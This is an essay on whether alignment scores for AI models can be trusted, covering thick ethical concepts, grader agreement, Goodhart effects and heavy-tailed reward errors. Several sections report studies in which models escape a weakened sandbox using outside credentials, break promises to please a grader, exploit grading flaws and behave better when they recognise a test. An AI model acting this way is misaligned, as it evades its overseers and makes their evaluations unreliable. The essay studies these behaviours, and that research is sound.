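Anthropic publishes an automated behavioural audit with its new Claude models. An AI investigator puts the model through simulated situations, and an AI judge grades the transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on this audit. In September it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that report, ranks Mythos 5.1 slightly below Opus 5 and ahead of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

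*Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises the results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The model averaged about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour. That average could mean that 40% of transcripts got a 2 and the rest a 1, or that about one in 22 got a 10 and the rest a 1. Most people would regard a model with the second set of grades as much more dangerous.

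Grades like these only rank individual transcripts, so averaging them, or calling a difference in averages slight, assumes that the grades are evenly spaced. Anthropic could avoid this assumption by reporting the share of transcripts at or above each grade. If one model had a smaller share at every grade, it would have the better average however the grades were spaced. Anthropic already has separate headings for harmful behaviour, inappropriate lack of cooperation and misleading users.

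Counting a specific act avoids the spacing problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

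These frequencies form a ratio scale, so we can say that Mythos 5 escaped almost 13 times as often as Mythos 5.2. But we can't say it is 13 times as misaligned without a rule for weighing escapes against lies, refusals and everything else the principal cares about. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is only about four scenarios, which could easily be chance. Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, so its escape rate may be different in real use.

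## Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

A researcher can count how often a system escapes from a sandbox without any view about what is good. It seems harder to grade a reply as honest, harmful or kind without such a view, because these words both describe the reply and evaluate it. Many alignment scores depend on grades like these. Some philosophers think nobody can fully separate the description from the evaluation. If they are right, a score for honesty or harm may reflect the graders' values as much as the system's behaviour.

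### Thick concepts and the outsider

In 1985, the philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts that both describe and evaluate "thick". Standard examples are "cruel", "selfish" and "courageous". "Good" and "wrong" are thin, because they evaluate something without describing it much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that calling an act selfish normally means judging it bad, but not every bad act is selfish, since a selfish act must also put the agent's own interests ahead of other people's. Williams described thick concepts as world-guided, because whether they apply depends on the facts, and action-guiding, because when they apply, there is often a reason for someone to act.

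John McDowell published the best-known argument about these concepts in 1981, without using the word "thick". *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg, 2007) quotes it at length. McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who wants to know which actions its members would praise. The outsider doesn't have to admire those actions, but McDowell doubts that the outsider could always predict how members will apply their word for the virtue to new cases without trying to make sense of their admiration.

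Suppose the virtue is honesty, and the outsider starts with the rule that honest people say only what they believe. The members don't call an actor dishonest for speaking false lines on stage, so the outsider adds an exception for plays. Then they call a car dealer dishonest for saying, truthfully, that a car passed its last inspection without mentioning that the inspection was nine years ago. The outsider can add that case too, but to predict the next one, the outsider probably has to understand what the members care about, such as being able to rely on what people tell them.

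The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If we could split a thick concept into an attitude and a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases, someone could learn to apply the concept to new cases without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody could learn to apply it that way.
3. So we can't split the concept like this.

R. M. Hare thought the second premise was plainly false, because someone who doesn't value kindness can still recognise the qualities that other people call kind and predict that they will use the word for someone with very similar qualities. Blomberg replies that Hare assumes a neutral description exists, which is the point in dispute. Any new case resembles the old ones in only some ways, and the outsider has to know which resemblances matter. Even so, Blomberg judges McDowell's argument remarkably weak for one cited so often by philosophers, partly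 because it relies on a contestable intuition about what the outsider could do.

A language model trained on a community's verdicts may predict new ones well, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that language models may approximate the meanings of many evaluative concepts. Such success would not show that McDowell's outsider could do the same, because language models have learned from a huge amount of text in which people explain what they admire and why.

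### An argument about measurement

McDowell's target was non-cognitivism, the view that value judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs that could be true or false. We can turn his argument into one about scores:

1. To measure honesty, somebody has to observe which of two replies or systems is more honest.
2. Only someone who exercises an evaluation can observe this.
3. So an honesty score records evaluative judgements.
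4. A score that records evaluative judgements doesn't measure a quantity that exists independently of them.
5. So an honesty score doesn't measure an independent quantity.

The first step assumes representational measurement. Latent-variable accounts allow indirect evidence instead, but the problem remains because researchers still have to decide which behaviour counts as evidence of honesty.

The second step could mean that graders must share the evaluation or only that they must understand it. McDowell's thought experiment supports at most the second, weaker reading. A historian who finds duelling absurd can learn which remarks counted as insults to a gentleman's honour, and a grader can apply a code of honesty that they personally find too strict. "Honest" may also be less evaluative than "cruel". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it might be vague whether "honest" is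 partly evaluative or purely descriptive. If two replies are identical except that one adds an invented citation, a grader needs little or no theory of honesty to rank them. The second step is more plausible when one reply contains a small false statement and the other leaves out something important.

The fourth step is the weakest, and McDowell would presumably reject it. According to Blomberg, philosophers who use McDowell's argument are typically realists about thick concepts. They think that some acts really are cruel, although only people with the right sensibility can recognise them. Similarly, it may take a trained radiologist to see a tumour on a scan, but the tumour doesn't depend on the radiologist. The comparison is imperfect, because a surgeon can check whether the tumour is there and nobody has a similar check for cruelty. But getting from "only evaluators can see it" to "it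 isn't there independently" requires a further premise, that there is nothing for evaluations to be right or wrong about. Many philosophers believe this, but it doesn't follow from the existence of thick concepts.

### Trying to take the evaluation out

Separabilists hold that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept are distinct, even if no single word expresses the descriptive part. In 2009, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka sketched how this could work. On their analysis, a courageous act is good because it involves accepting harm or risk for the sake of goods greater than that harm. Someone who doesn't know which goods are greater can't tell which acts are courageous. So Elstein and Hurka can agree with McDowell that an outsider would fail to apply the concept correctly, and still say that it has separate parts.

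This is a good response to McDowell, but it doesn't provide a value-free score. A rubric might similarly define a harmful reply as one that helps people do more damage than its benefits justify. This definition separates the description from the evaluation, but a grader reading a reply about a pesticide that is also poisonous to people still has to weigh the damage against the benefits.

Pekka Väyrynen goes further and argues that speakers normally take the overall evaluation for granted in the background, and that it isn't part of a thick word's meaning at all. Some people object to the word "chaste" because they don't think sexual restraint makes anyone better. They avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but also "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?" If the praise were part of what the first sentence asserts, denying that sentence or turning it into a question shouldn't commit the speaker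 to the praise. The background view explains why the objectors dislike all three, and why someone can say that, whether or not it is a good thing, Isolde can truthfully be described as chaste.

The evidence is not conclusive. It sounds wrong to say "taking the last piece of cake is selfish, but I don't mean that it's bad in any way", as we would expect if the evaluation were part of the meaning. Brent Kyle, who thinks it is part of the meaning, has a different explanation for the objectors' reluctance. He says they believe that nothing is chaste, and that asking whether Isolde is chaste suggests that she might be.

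If Väyrynen is right, graders can report that a reply is honest without approving of it, so whether it is honest and whether honesty was called for are separate questions. But they may still have to make evaluations to apply the word. On Väyrynen's view, the meaning of a thick word can include evaluations, like the "greater goods" in the analysis of courage, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that thick words can rarely be paraphrased in neutral terms, even roughly.

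### What agreement between graders shows

A developer might reply that this matters little if trained graders agree. We trust a thermometer because it gives the same reading under the same conditions, and a panel of graders who reliably give the same grades could be a measuring instrument too.

If graders work independently and agree on replies they haven't seen before far more often than chance would predict, they are probably responding to the same features of the replies, so a grade reflects more than one person's mood. But their agreement doesn't show that those features amount to honesty, since graders could all be favouring longer answers or a confident tone. Agreement about which of two replies is more honest also doesn't show that the steps between grades are equal.

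Graders can also agree because they all learned the same standard, even though another group would have learned a different one. Suppose two panels grade 100 replies from each of two systems. The strict panel counts a reply as dishonest if it leaves out an unwelcome truth that the user would want to know, while the lenient panel considers the omission tactful. Both count invented facts as dishonest, and no reply has both faults.

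| System | Leaves out an unwelcome truth | Invents a fact | Dishonest, strict panel | Dishonest, lenient panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

The strict panel rates system B as more honest, while the lenient panel favors system A. Members of each panel might agree with one another about every reply, so measuring agreement within a panel would not reveal that the two panels disagree.

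Comparing one test with another may not reveal it either. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova complains that researchers mostly test well-being questionnaires against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour, which hides the value judgements instead of addressing them. A developer who checks one AI judge against another takes a similar risk if both learned from the same guidelines.

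In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) show how hard it can be to agree. They graded 94 papers on value alignment with a rubric, and at least two annotators read each paper. They report that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, although 90% treated them as measurable. They classified 66% as having a thin conception of values and 3% as having a thick one.

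Their rubric calls a conception thin if it is "entirely instrumental, evaluative and calculative", and thick if it is descriptive and situated in a society. This sense of "thick" is closer to the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description" of human activities, which needn't evaluate anything, than to Williams's idea. To apply the rubric, an annotator has to judge how much social context is enough. The annotators agreed on only 52.8% of these classifications, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.073. The figures of 66% and 3% are therefore weak evidence about the papers.

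High agreement can be equally uninformative. The annotators agreed 86.8% of the time on which humans' values a paper concerned, yet alpha was 0.000. This can happen when nearly all the papers get the same answer. Two annotators who each gave the common answer at random 93% of the time would agree 87% of the time. Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at about 85%, although the 15 figures they list average about 70%.

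Thick concepts probably don't explain all the disagreement. The annotators agreed only 63.7% of the time on how many raters a paper used, which looks like a matter of fact. Perhaps the papers were unclear or the annotators overlooked a sentence. Researchers could ask annotators to explain their answers to find out whether low agreement comes from differing values or from carelessness.

### Mixed claims in the science of well-being

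Psychologists and economists have faced the same difficulty with well-being for much longer. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, introduces the term "mixed claim" for an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One example is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists variously define well-being as a favourable balance of emotions, satisfaction with one's life, or good functioning, and choosing between these definitions means taking a view about what makes a life go well. The claim that a training method makes models more honest is also a mixed claim.

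Ernest Nagel proposed in 1961 that scientists should only estimate how far something has the features of a given ideal and leave it to others to appraise the ideal. A developer who followed this advice would say "if honesty means making no false statements, this method makes models more honest", without endorsing that definition of honesty.

Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose which definition to test. Researchers could adopt the community's definition, but people within a community disagree. They could test every definition, but there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God or as a meditative state. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or democratic bodies, but value judgements keep coming up during the research. For example, psychologists who define well-being as authentic happiness still have to decide what counts as authentic. A developer who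 defines honesty as not misleading users still has to decide, reply by reply, whether a rounded figure or a missing caveat is misleading.

Alexandrova also thinks that a strict division of labour would waste what researchers learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to children's well-being because they knew how growing up in institutions affected orphans. Similarly, developers who have read thousands of misleading replies may know more than most people about how replies can mislead.

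These objections show that Nagel's conditional claims don't remove the value judgements from research. The conditional form is still worth using for a published score, because readers can see the definition, discount the result if they reject it, and recognize what the test was bound to miss. A life satisfaction questionnaire can't show that someone who constantly complains is doing well, and a test that counts only false statements can't detect a system that misleads people with true ones.

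Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science but guard against two dangers. These are imposition, when researchers use a conception of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, and inattention, when researchers don't notice they are making a value judgement. A Treasury economist gave a pure example of inattention by telling a British civil servant that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Alexandrova proposes to bring the value assumptions in methods into the open, check whether a result survives disagreement about them, and consult the people concerned. For the two systems above, the second step would quickly show that the ranking depends on whether leaving out an unwelcome truth is dishonest.

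*Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) goes beyond consultation and proposes coproduction. It says that researchers can treat a thick concept as a technical term or make the value judgement themselves, but that the responsible course, especially for public policy, is to settle that judgement through a legitimate political process. In a pilot project, people who worked for or received help from a British charity helped choose a definition of well-being and the questions for measuring it. A developer could ask an assistant's users whether they regard tactful omissions as dishonest, and then use the panel that matches their answer.

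People other than users may also deserve a say in which values a measure reflects. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder thinks measures should generally reflect the values of the whole democratic public, because tailoring them to particular groups could undermine trust in science.

### What seismologists gave up

Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, argues that coproduction assumes, without support, that an attribute can be successfully quantified in many different ways, enough for each group of stakeholders to have its own measure. The title refers to aligning measures, not AI systems. Ohnesorge counts an attribute as successfully quantified only if it has at least a justified interval scale, on which differences stay stable under controlled conditions and agree across instruments. Physicists took decades or centuries to achieve this for some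 attributes. The pilot projects can't support the assumption, because it is disputed whether well-being and mental health are quantities at all.

Ohnesorge's evidence comes from the measurement of earthquakes. Early scales such as the Rossi–Forel scale graded an earthquake's intensity at each place from 1 to 10. The Rossi–Forel scale is in effect a rubric for harm, and some of its criteria require graders to evaluate. One criterion, a seismograph reading, needs no evaluation, but a grader can't recognise "general panic" without some understanding of fear. To apply "great disaster", one of the most serious criteria, the grader has to judge how bad the losses are.

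A rubric for harmful AI replies could similarly mix descriptive and evaluative criteria. A grader needs only a list to apply "names a banned chemical", but must understand what attackers want to apply "gives serious help to an attacker". "Causes unacceptable harm" requires the grader to decide which harms are unacceptable.

Earthquake intensity maps made from residents' reports helped identify dangerous areas and guide building laws. But there was no evidence that the steps between grades on the intensity scales were equal, and seismograph readings, people's reactions and damage to buildings could indicate different grades for the same earthquake in the same place.

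In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale that gave each earthquake one number,

M = log₁₀(A / A₀(d)),

where A is the largest amplitude on a seismogram at distance d and A₀(d) is the amplitude of a standard shock at that distance. A tenfold increase in amplitude adds 1 to the magnitude. Keiiti Aki's later moment scale uses the area, displacement and rigidity of the fault, which together roughly indicate how much energy the earthquake released. Seismologists can measure an earthquake's moment consistently across regions and instruments. But they had to redefine "earthquake size" as a property of the source, and a single number for the source was of little use for mapping the risk to particular places. In this century, seismologists revived intensity scales based on people's reports.

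Ohnesorge concludes that scientists will frequently have to choose between quantifying an attribute and serving the values that made people care about it, but one case can show only that this sometimes happens. The lesson is also different for alignment, because a magnitude scale that means little to residents still measures earthquakes, while a number that had lost its connection with what people value would no longer measure alignment with their values. The example gives developers a reason to doubt that honesty or harm will be measured on an interval scale, but not a reason to leave people's values out of the rubric. It doesn't affect scores that only rank systems.

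The revival of intensity scales also gives some support to using people as instruments. In a 2007 paper that Ohnesorge cites, Gail Atkinson and David Wald called residents' reports a "surprisingly good measure" of ground motion. Seismologists can compare those reports with instrument readings, but developers have no such instrument for honesty in general. They can check parts of it, such as whether a cited paper exists.

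### What a preference leaves out

Collecting preference data doesn't require a rubric, because raters only say which reply they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this leaves out too much. A preference only orders two options, so it is a thin concept, and so is a utility function fitted to preferences. People's reasons for their preferences often involve thick concepts such as honesty and helpfulness.

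Suppose two raters prefer a short, frank reply to a long, flattering one. One wants honesty and the other wants brevity, but their preference data are identical. If the next choice is between a long, honest reply and a short, misleading one, they will disagree. A reward model trained only on the first choice has no basis for predicting that disagreement. More comparisons would help separate the two reasons, but it is hard to vary every possible reason independently.

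Developers could try to give a reward model honesty and helpfulness as separate inputs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is an improvement but too simple, because these concepts aren't surface features of a reply. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance, someone has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the action helped them do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under each concept, then weighs the concepts against one another where possible, which can leave some options unranked, and finally decides.

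Julia Li (2026) reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that Edelman and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a model of a value should include information about why it deserves to be a norm. Without this information, a system might treat habits produced by addiction or manipulation as things people value. A gambler who keeps choosing the betting page reveals a preference, but might say on reflection that it isn't worth satisfying. Models that include this information could help developers see what a score represents and let users challenge it. They wouldn't make the score value-free, because deciding whether a norm is justified is also an evaluation.

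### Which numbers the argument rules out

Thick concepts don't prevent us from assigning numbers. If a panel's judgements of "at least as honest as" are complete and transitive, numbers can represent their order, even if every judgement is evaluative. Any ranking of outcomes by value is evaluative by definition, so this is no objection to representing it with numbers.

Thick concepts also do not rule out a single number for alignment as a whole. It may be impossible to weigh honesty against kindness, but this problem of incommensurability would arise even if both words were purely descriptive. It can also arise within honesty, since a grader may not know how to compare an invented fact with a misleading omission.

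The argument does rule out most value-free scores for honesty or harm. A developer can avoid asking graders to evaluate by having them count specific acts, such as invented citations, but deciding which acts matter is a value judgement. The developer could also measure how often a system chooses the same option from a pair as one particular person did. A clerk with no opinion about honesty could count the matches, but only because that person has already evaluated the options, and the developer still has to choose the person and the pairs.

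The numbers are still informative if the developer publishes the standard behind them. In this case, 75% of system A's replies are honest by the strict panel's standard, and 95% are honest by the lenient panel's. The strict panel's figure is more useful to a user who wants to hear unwelcome truths.

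## What optimisation does to an alignment score

Whichever panel's standard a developer publishes, the developer will probably also use the resulting score to choose between versions of a system and to train the next one. Optimising the score in this way may weaken its link to the alignment it is supposed to track, which is called a Goodhart effect. The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975, and people now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example from 1902, when French officials in Hanoi offered a reward for every dead rat and some residents responded by breeding rats.

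It is tempting to conclude that no score can measure alignment. On this argument, a valid score would have to keep its meaning when developers train systems on it or use it to select them, and Goodhart's law implies that none can. But Goodhart effects have several causes, and some do much more damage than others. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants in 2018, and a similar list works for alignment:

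- Developers pick systems whose scores contain lucky errors.
- The score omits something that people care about.
- Training produces behaviour outside the range in which anyone checked the score.
- The system responds to being scored.

### Lucky errors

Suppose each system's score is its true alignment plus an error. Across systems, the two parts are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A system with a high score is probably better aligned than average and also luckier than average. Because the two parts have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average:

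E(true alignment | score = s) = s/2.

The higher a system's score, the further its expected true alignment falls below that score. A system that scores 2 has an expected true alignment of 1, a shortfall of 1, while a system that scores 4 has an expected true alignment of 2, a shortfall of 2.

A higher score still predicts better alignment. The system that scores 4 is better aligned than the one that scores 2 about 84% of the time. Searching through more systems also keeps helping. The best score among 100 systems averages about 3.5, which implies a true alignment of about 1.8. Among 10,000 systems, the best score averages about 5.4, which implies 2.7. A developer who could see true alignment directly would reach 2.5 with 100 systems and 3.9 with 10,000, so the errors reduce the benefit of selection but don't eliminate it.

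The developer could correct the exaggeration by halving every score, which leaves the order unchanged. If the errors had three times the variance of true alignment, the developer would divide by four instead. This Goodhart effect is real but mild, and it doesn't support the claim that a score loses its meaning whenever someone selects on it.

### Errors with heavy tails

This result depends on how the errors are distributed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Alignment scores might have heavy-tailed errors if, for example, an occasional system found a bug in the grading software and got an enormous score.

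The table compares normally distributed errors with errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. True alignment is normally distributed in both cases.

| Score | Expected true alignment, normal errors | Expected true alignment, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed errors, expected alignment peaks at a score of a little over 3 and then falls back towards the average. A score of 20 could come from an extraordinarily well-aligned system or from a huge error, and the error is far more likely. The developer can't fix this by rescaling the scores, because rescaling keeps them in the same order, and above the peak a higher score means lower expected alignment.

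Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They study the expected true value of everything that scores above a threshold, as the threshold rises. Both results assume that the errors are independent of true value. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than true value, the expected true value falls back to the overall average, so selection eventually gives no improvement. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

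They find a similar problem in training. Developers commonly penalise a language model for drifting from the original model, using KL divergence, a measure of the gap between the two models' probability distributions. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model could earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty by very occasionally giving a wildly overrated response, while being no better than the original.

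Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models and found little sign of them. One model's rewards for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normal, though its rewards for random text were harder to classify. This is only moderately reassuring, because the theorem for light tails also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. A scale from 1 to 10 avoids the worst case because it limits the size of errors, but a developer who selects hard enough may end up with a group of systems that all score 10.

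### Something left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an early formal account of optimising an incomplete measure. In its example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The designer measures only revenue and engagement quality and has the system maximise those.

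Suppose revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16. At first, revenue and engagement can each rise to about 3.7 without reducing the other two, which brings the total to 19.5. Any further gain in revenue and engagement requires reducing diversity and well-being. If the system raises the first two equally and lowers the other two equally, the total still rises a little, to 20 when all four amounts are 5, and then falls. If no amount can go below zero, the process ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0. The measured part, revenue plus engagement, has risen from 4 to 14.1, but the true total has fallen from 16 to 14.1.

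Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of any attribute is always better and always uses up resources. They prove that if optimisation converges, it leaves every attribute omitted from the score at its minimum. They then add the condition that, for any level of true utility, the states that reach it within the resource limit form a closed and bounded set. This roughly means that no attribute can rise or fall forever without true utility dropping below that level. Under this condition, optimisation pushes true utility below any given level, as long as the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

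The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), considers this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. If the recommendation system had started at 2, 2, 3 and 3, ending at 14.1 would have been an improvement on its starting total of 10. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible level, and optimisation can do harm even under those functions.

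Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute omitted from a measure is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, fully optimising the incomplete measure leaves us worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance needs only an ordering of states by how good they are, and Neth notes that the ordering may leave some pairs of states unranked. So optimising an incomplete score can do harm even if human values have no unit and can't rank every option.

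Adding the missing attributes doesn't fully solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent whose objective includes everything people care about but makes different trade-offs. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction may still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible. How bad this can get depends on the frontier, the set of outcomes where improving one attribute means worsening another. Some agent of this kind will choose the point on the frontier that people consider worst.

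### Where nobody checked

Cross and colleagues also study almost perfect measures. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, and people value the four possible outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. An agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. It is right about three of the four outcomes, but it will cause a crash because that is the outcome it values most.

Suppose a score ranks 1,000 outcomes correctly except that it puts the worst one first. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are then in the wrong order, so pairwise agreement, one of the formulas for degree of alignment, is 99.8%. But a system that maximised the score would always choose the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues prove that a single disagreement is enough to allow this, unless people regard some outcome as perfect. When outcomes vary continuously, no check that tolerates even a tiny error can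 rule it out, because a score can match people's values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the outcome they like least.

These theorems show that catastrophic measures exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that the measure with the spike isn't particularly natural, and they expect most natural measures that pass a strict check to be well aligned. But a random check is poor protection because an optimiser selects the outcomes with the highest scores, and an error that is very rare in the test data may be common among those outcomes.

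Leo Gao and colleagues observed a less dramatic version in language models in 2023. As they trained models further against an imperfect reward model, performance rose and then fell. They measured performance with a larger reward model that stood in for people, so the experiment shows how one reward model's scores diverge from another's.

### Learning to please the grader

The errors described so far don't depend on whether the system can tell that it is being scored. Some language models also respond to information about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

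A model that does what its developer wants and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the developer wants what the grader rewards. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other on documents in which these preferences were swapped. None of the documents showed a model acting on this information.

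Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job.

| What the documents described the grader as rewarding | Early version keeps its promise | Late version keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 76% | 91% |
| Finishing the task | 60% | 13% |

If we treat these percentages as honesty scores, the late version is more honest than the early one in the first row and much less honest in the second. The ranking depends on what the models have learned about the grader. A developer who tested only cases where the models had learned that the grader rewards honesty would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

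Late versions also sided with the grader more often than early ones did in a test of neutral coding habits, such as which quotation marks to use. The model's choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less over training. Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in a way that led it to cheat. Changing the grader's supposed preference shifted this model's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

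This is fairly strong evidence that training against a grader can teach a model to follow the grader. But the evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents might also change a model in unintended ways, and models with safety training may behave differently.

### Recognising a test

A model can also change its behaviour if it recognises that it is being tested, even if nobody trained it on that test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, then added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

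Across a wider set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But it also exploited grading flaws in an ordinary programming task, and peralice tentatively thinks the two models lie and exploit weak graders about equally often. If so, much of the difference in their benchmark scores comes from how well each model recognises an obvious trap.

Recognising a test can also lower a model's score. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57–84% of test runs but only 5–24% of real sessions.

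Success seems to have depended more on what the models thought was being tested than on whether they noticed the test. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they decided it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the match between test and real sessions is approximate. Still, a developer can't correct for an effect like this as easily as for normal errors, because even its direction varies.

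Researchers can't rely on models to mention that they have noticed a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy think tank IAPS, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones from the internal activity of any of six models, though this doesn't show that the models act on the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested.

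Changing a model's internal activity gives more direct evidence. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report on one such experiment. When Anthropic suppressed an internal signal that distinguishes tests from conversations, the model's misaligned behaviour increased moderately, to above Claude Opus 4.5's usual rate but below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Suppressing other such signals had much smaller effects.

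### Valid for which use?

None of this shows that degrees of alignment don't exist. The example with normal errors assumes that every system has a true degree of alignment, and Neth's condition assumes a true ordering of states. Without some such standard, we couldn't say that a score falls short.

These results concern the instruments used to measure alignment, and they don't show that alignment itself is unmeasurable. If drivers brake when they see a speed camera, its readings are a poor guide to how fast they usually drive, even if each reading is accurate. A hidden camera could still measure their usual speed. The theorems also don't show that every instrument fails, since each depends on conditions about the errors, the omitted attributes or the amount of optimisation.

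A defender of the original argument can reply that developers want an alignment score for training systems and deciding which to release, and that a measure that fails under its intended use isn't valid for that use. Many test theorists think about validity this way. A school exam, for example, may be useful for identifying pupils who need help but bad for setting teachers' pay, because tying pay to results gives teachers a reason to drill pupils on likely questions.

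This reply is convincing, and it means more work for developers. Validating a score on systems that nobody trained to do well on it doesn't show whether the score works as a training reward. But the reply's conclusion is narrower than the original argument's. The same score can be valid for comparing two systems from other companies and invalid for training a third. It can also be good enough for choosing among 100 candidates but not for searching billions of possible responses. And anyone who agrees with Borsboom that a test is valid if the attribute exists and causes the differences in scores could say that the exam remains valid until students are drilled for it.

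### Held-out tests and weaker optimisation

Developers can keep a second test that they never use for training or selection. In the example with normal errors, a system chosen for its score of 4 would average 2 on this second test if its errors were fresh, which equals the system's expected true alignment.

The second test reveals the full exaggeration only if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose half of the error variance comes from something the tests share, such as a preference for confident answers. The system would then average 3 on the second test, and the developer would discover only half of the exaggeration. The second test also stops being held out once developers start choosing systems by its results. A model that recognises the first test may well recognise the second too.

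More realistic tests may make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating* describes how researchers simulated a model's deployment to find blind spots in traditional evaluations. But according to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that models can detect even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. Monitoring real use avoids that problem but can only begin after release.

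Another approach is to optimise less. Neth discusses stopping as soon as things start to get worse, which for the recommendation system would mean stopping at a total of 20. This requires only judging whether things are getting better or worse, not a complete measure of value. But somebody has to judge that without relying on the score, and the damage may take time to appear.

Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best one. In the example with 1,000 outcomes, a quantilizer that used the top 10% would choose the disaster 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser would always choose it. But a quantilizer usually passes up the best outcome even when the score is right.

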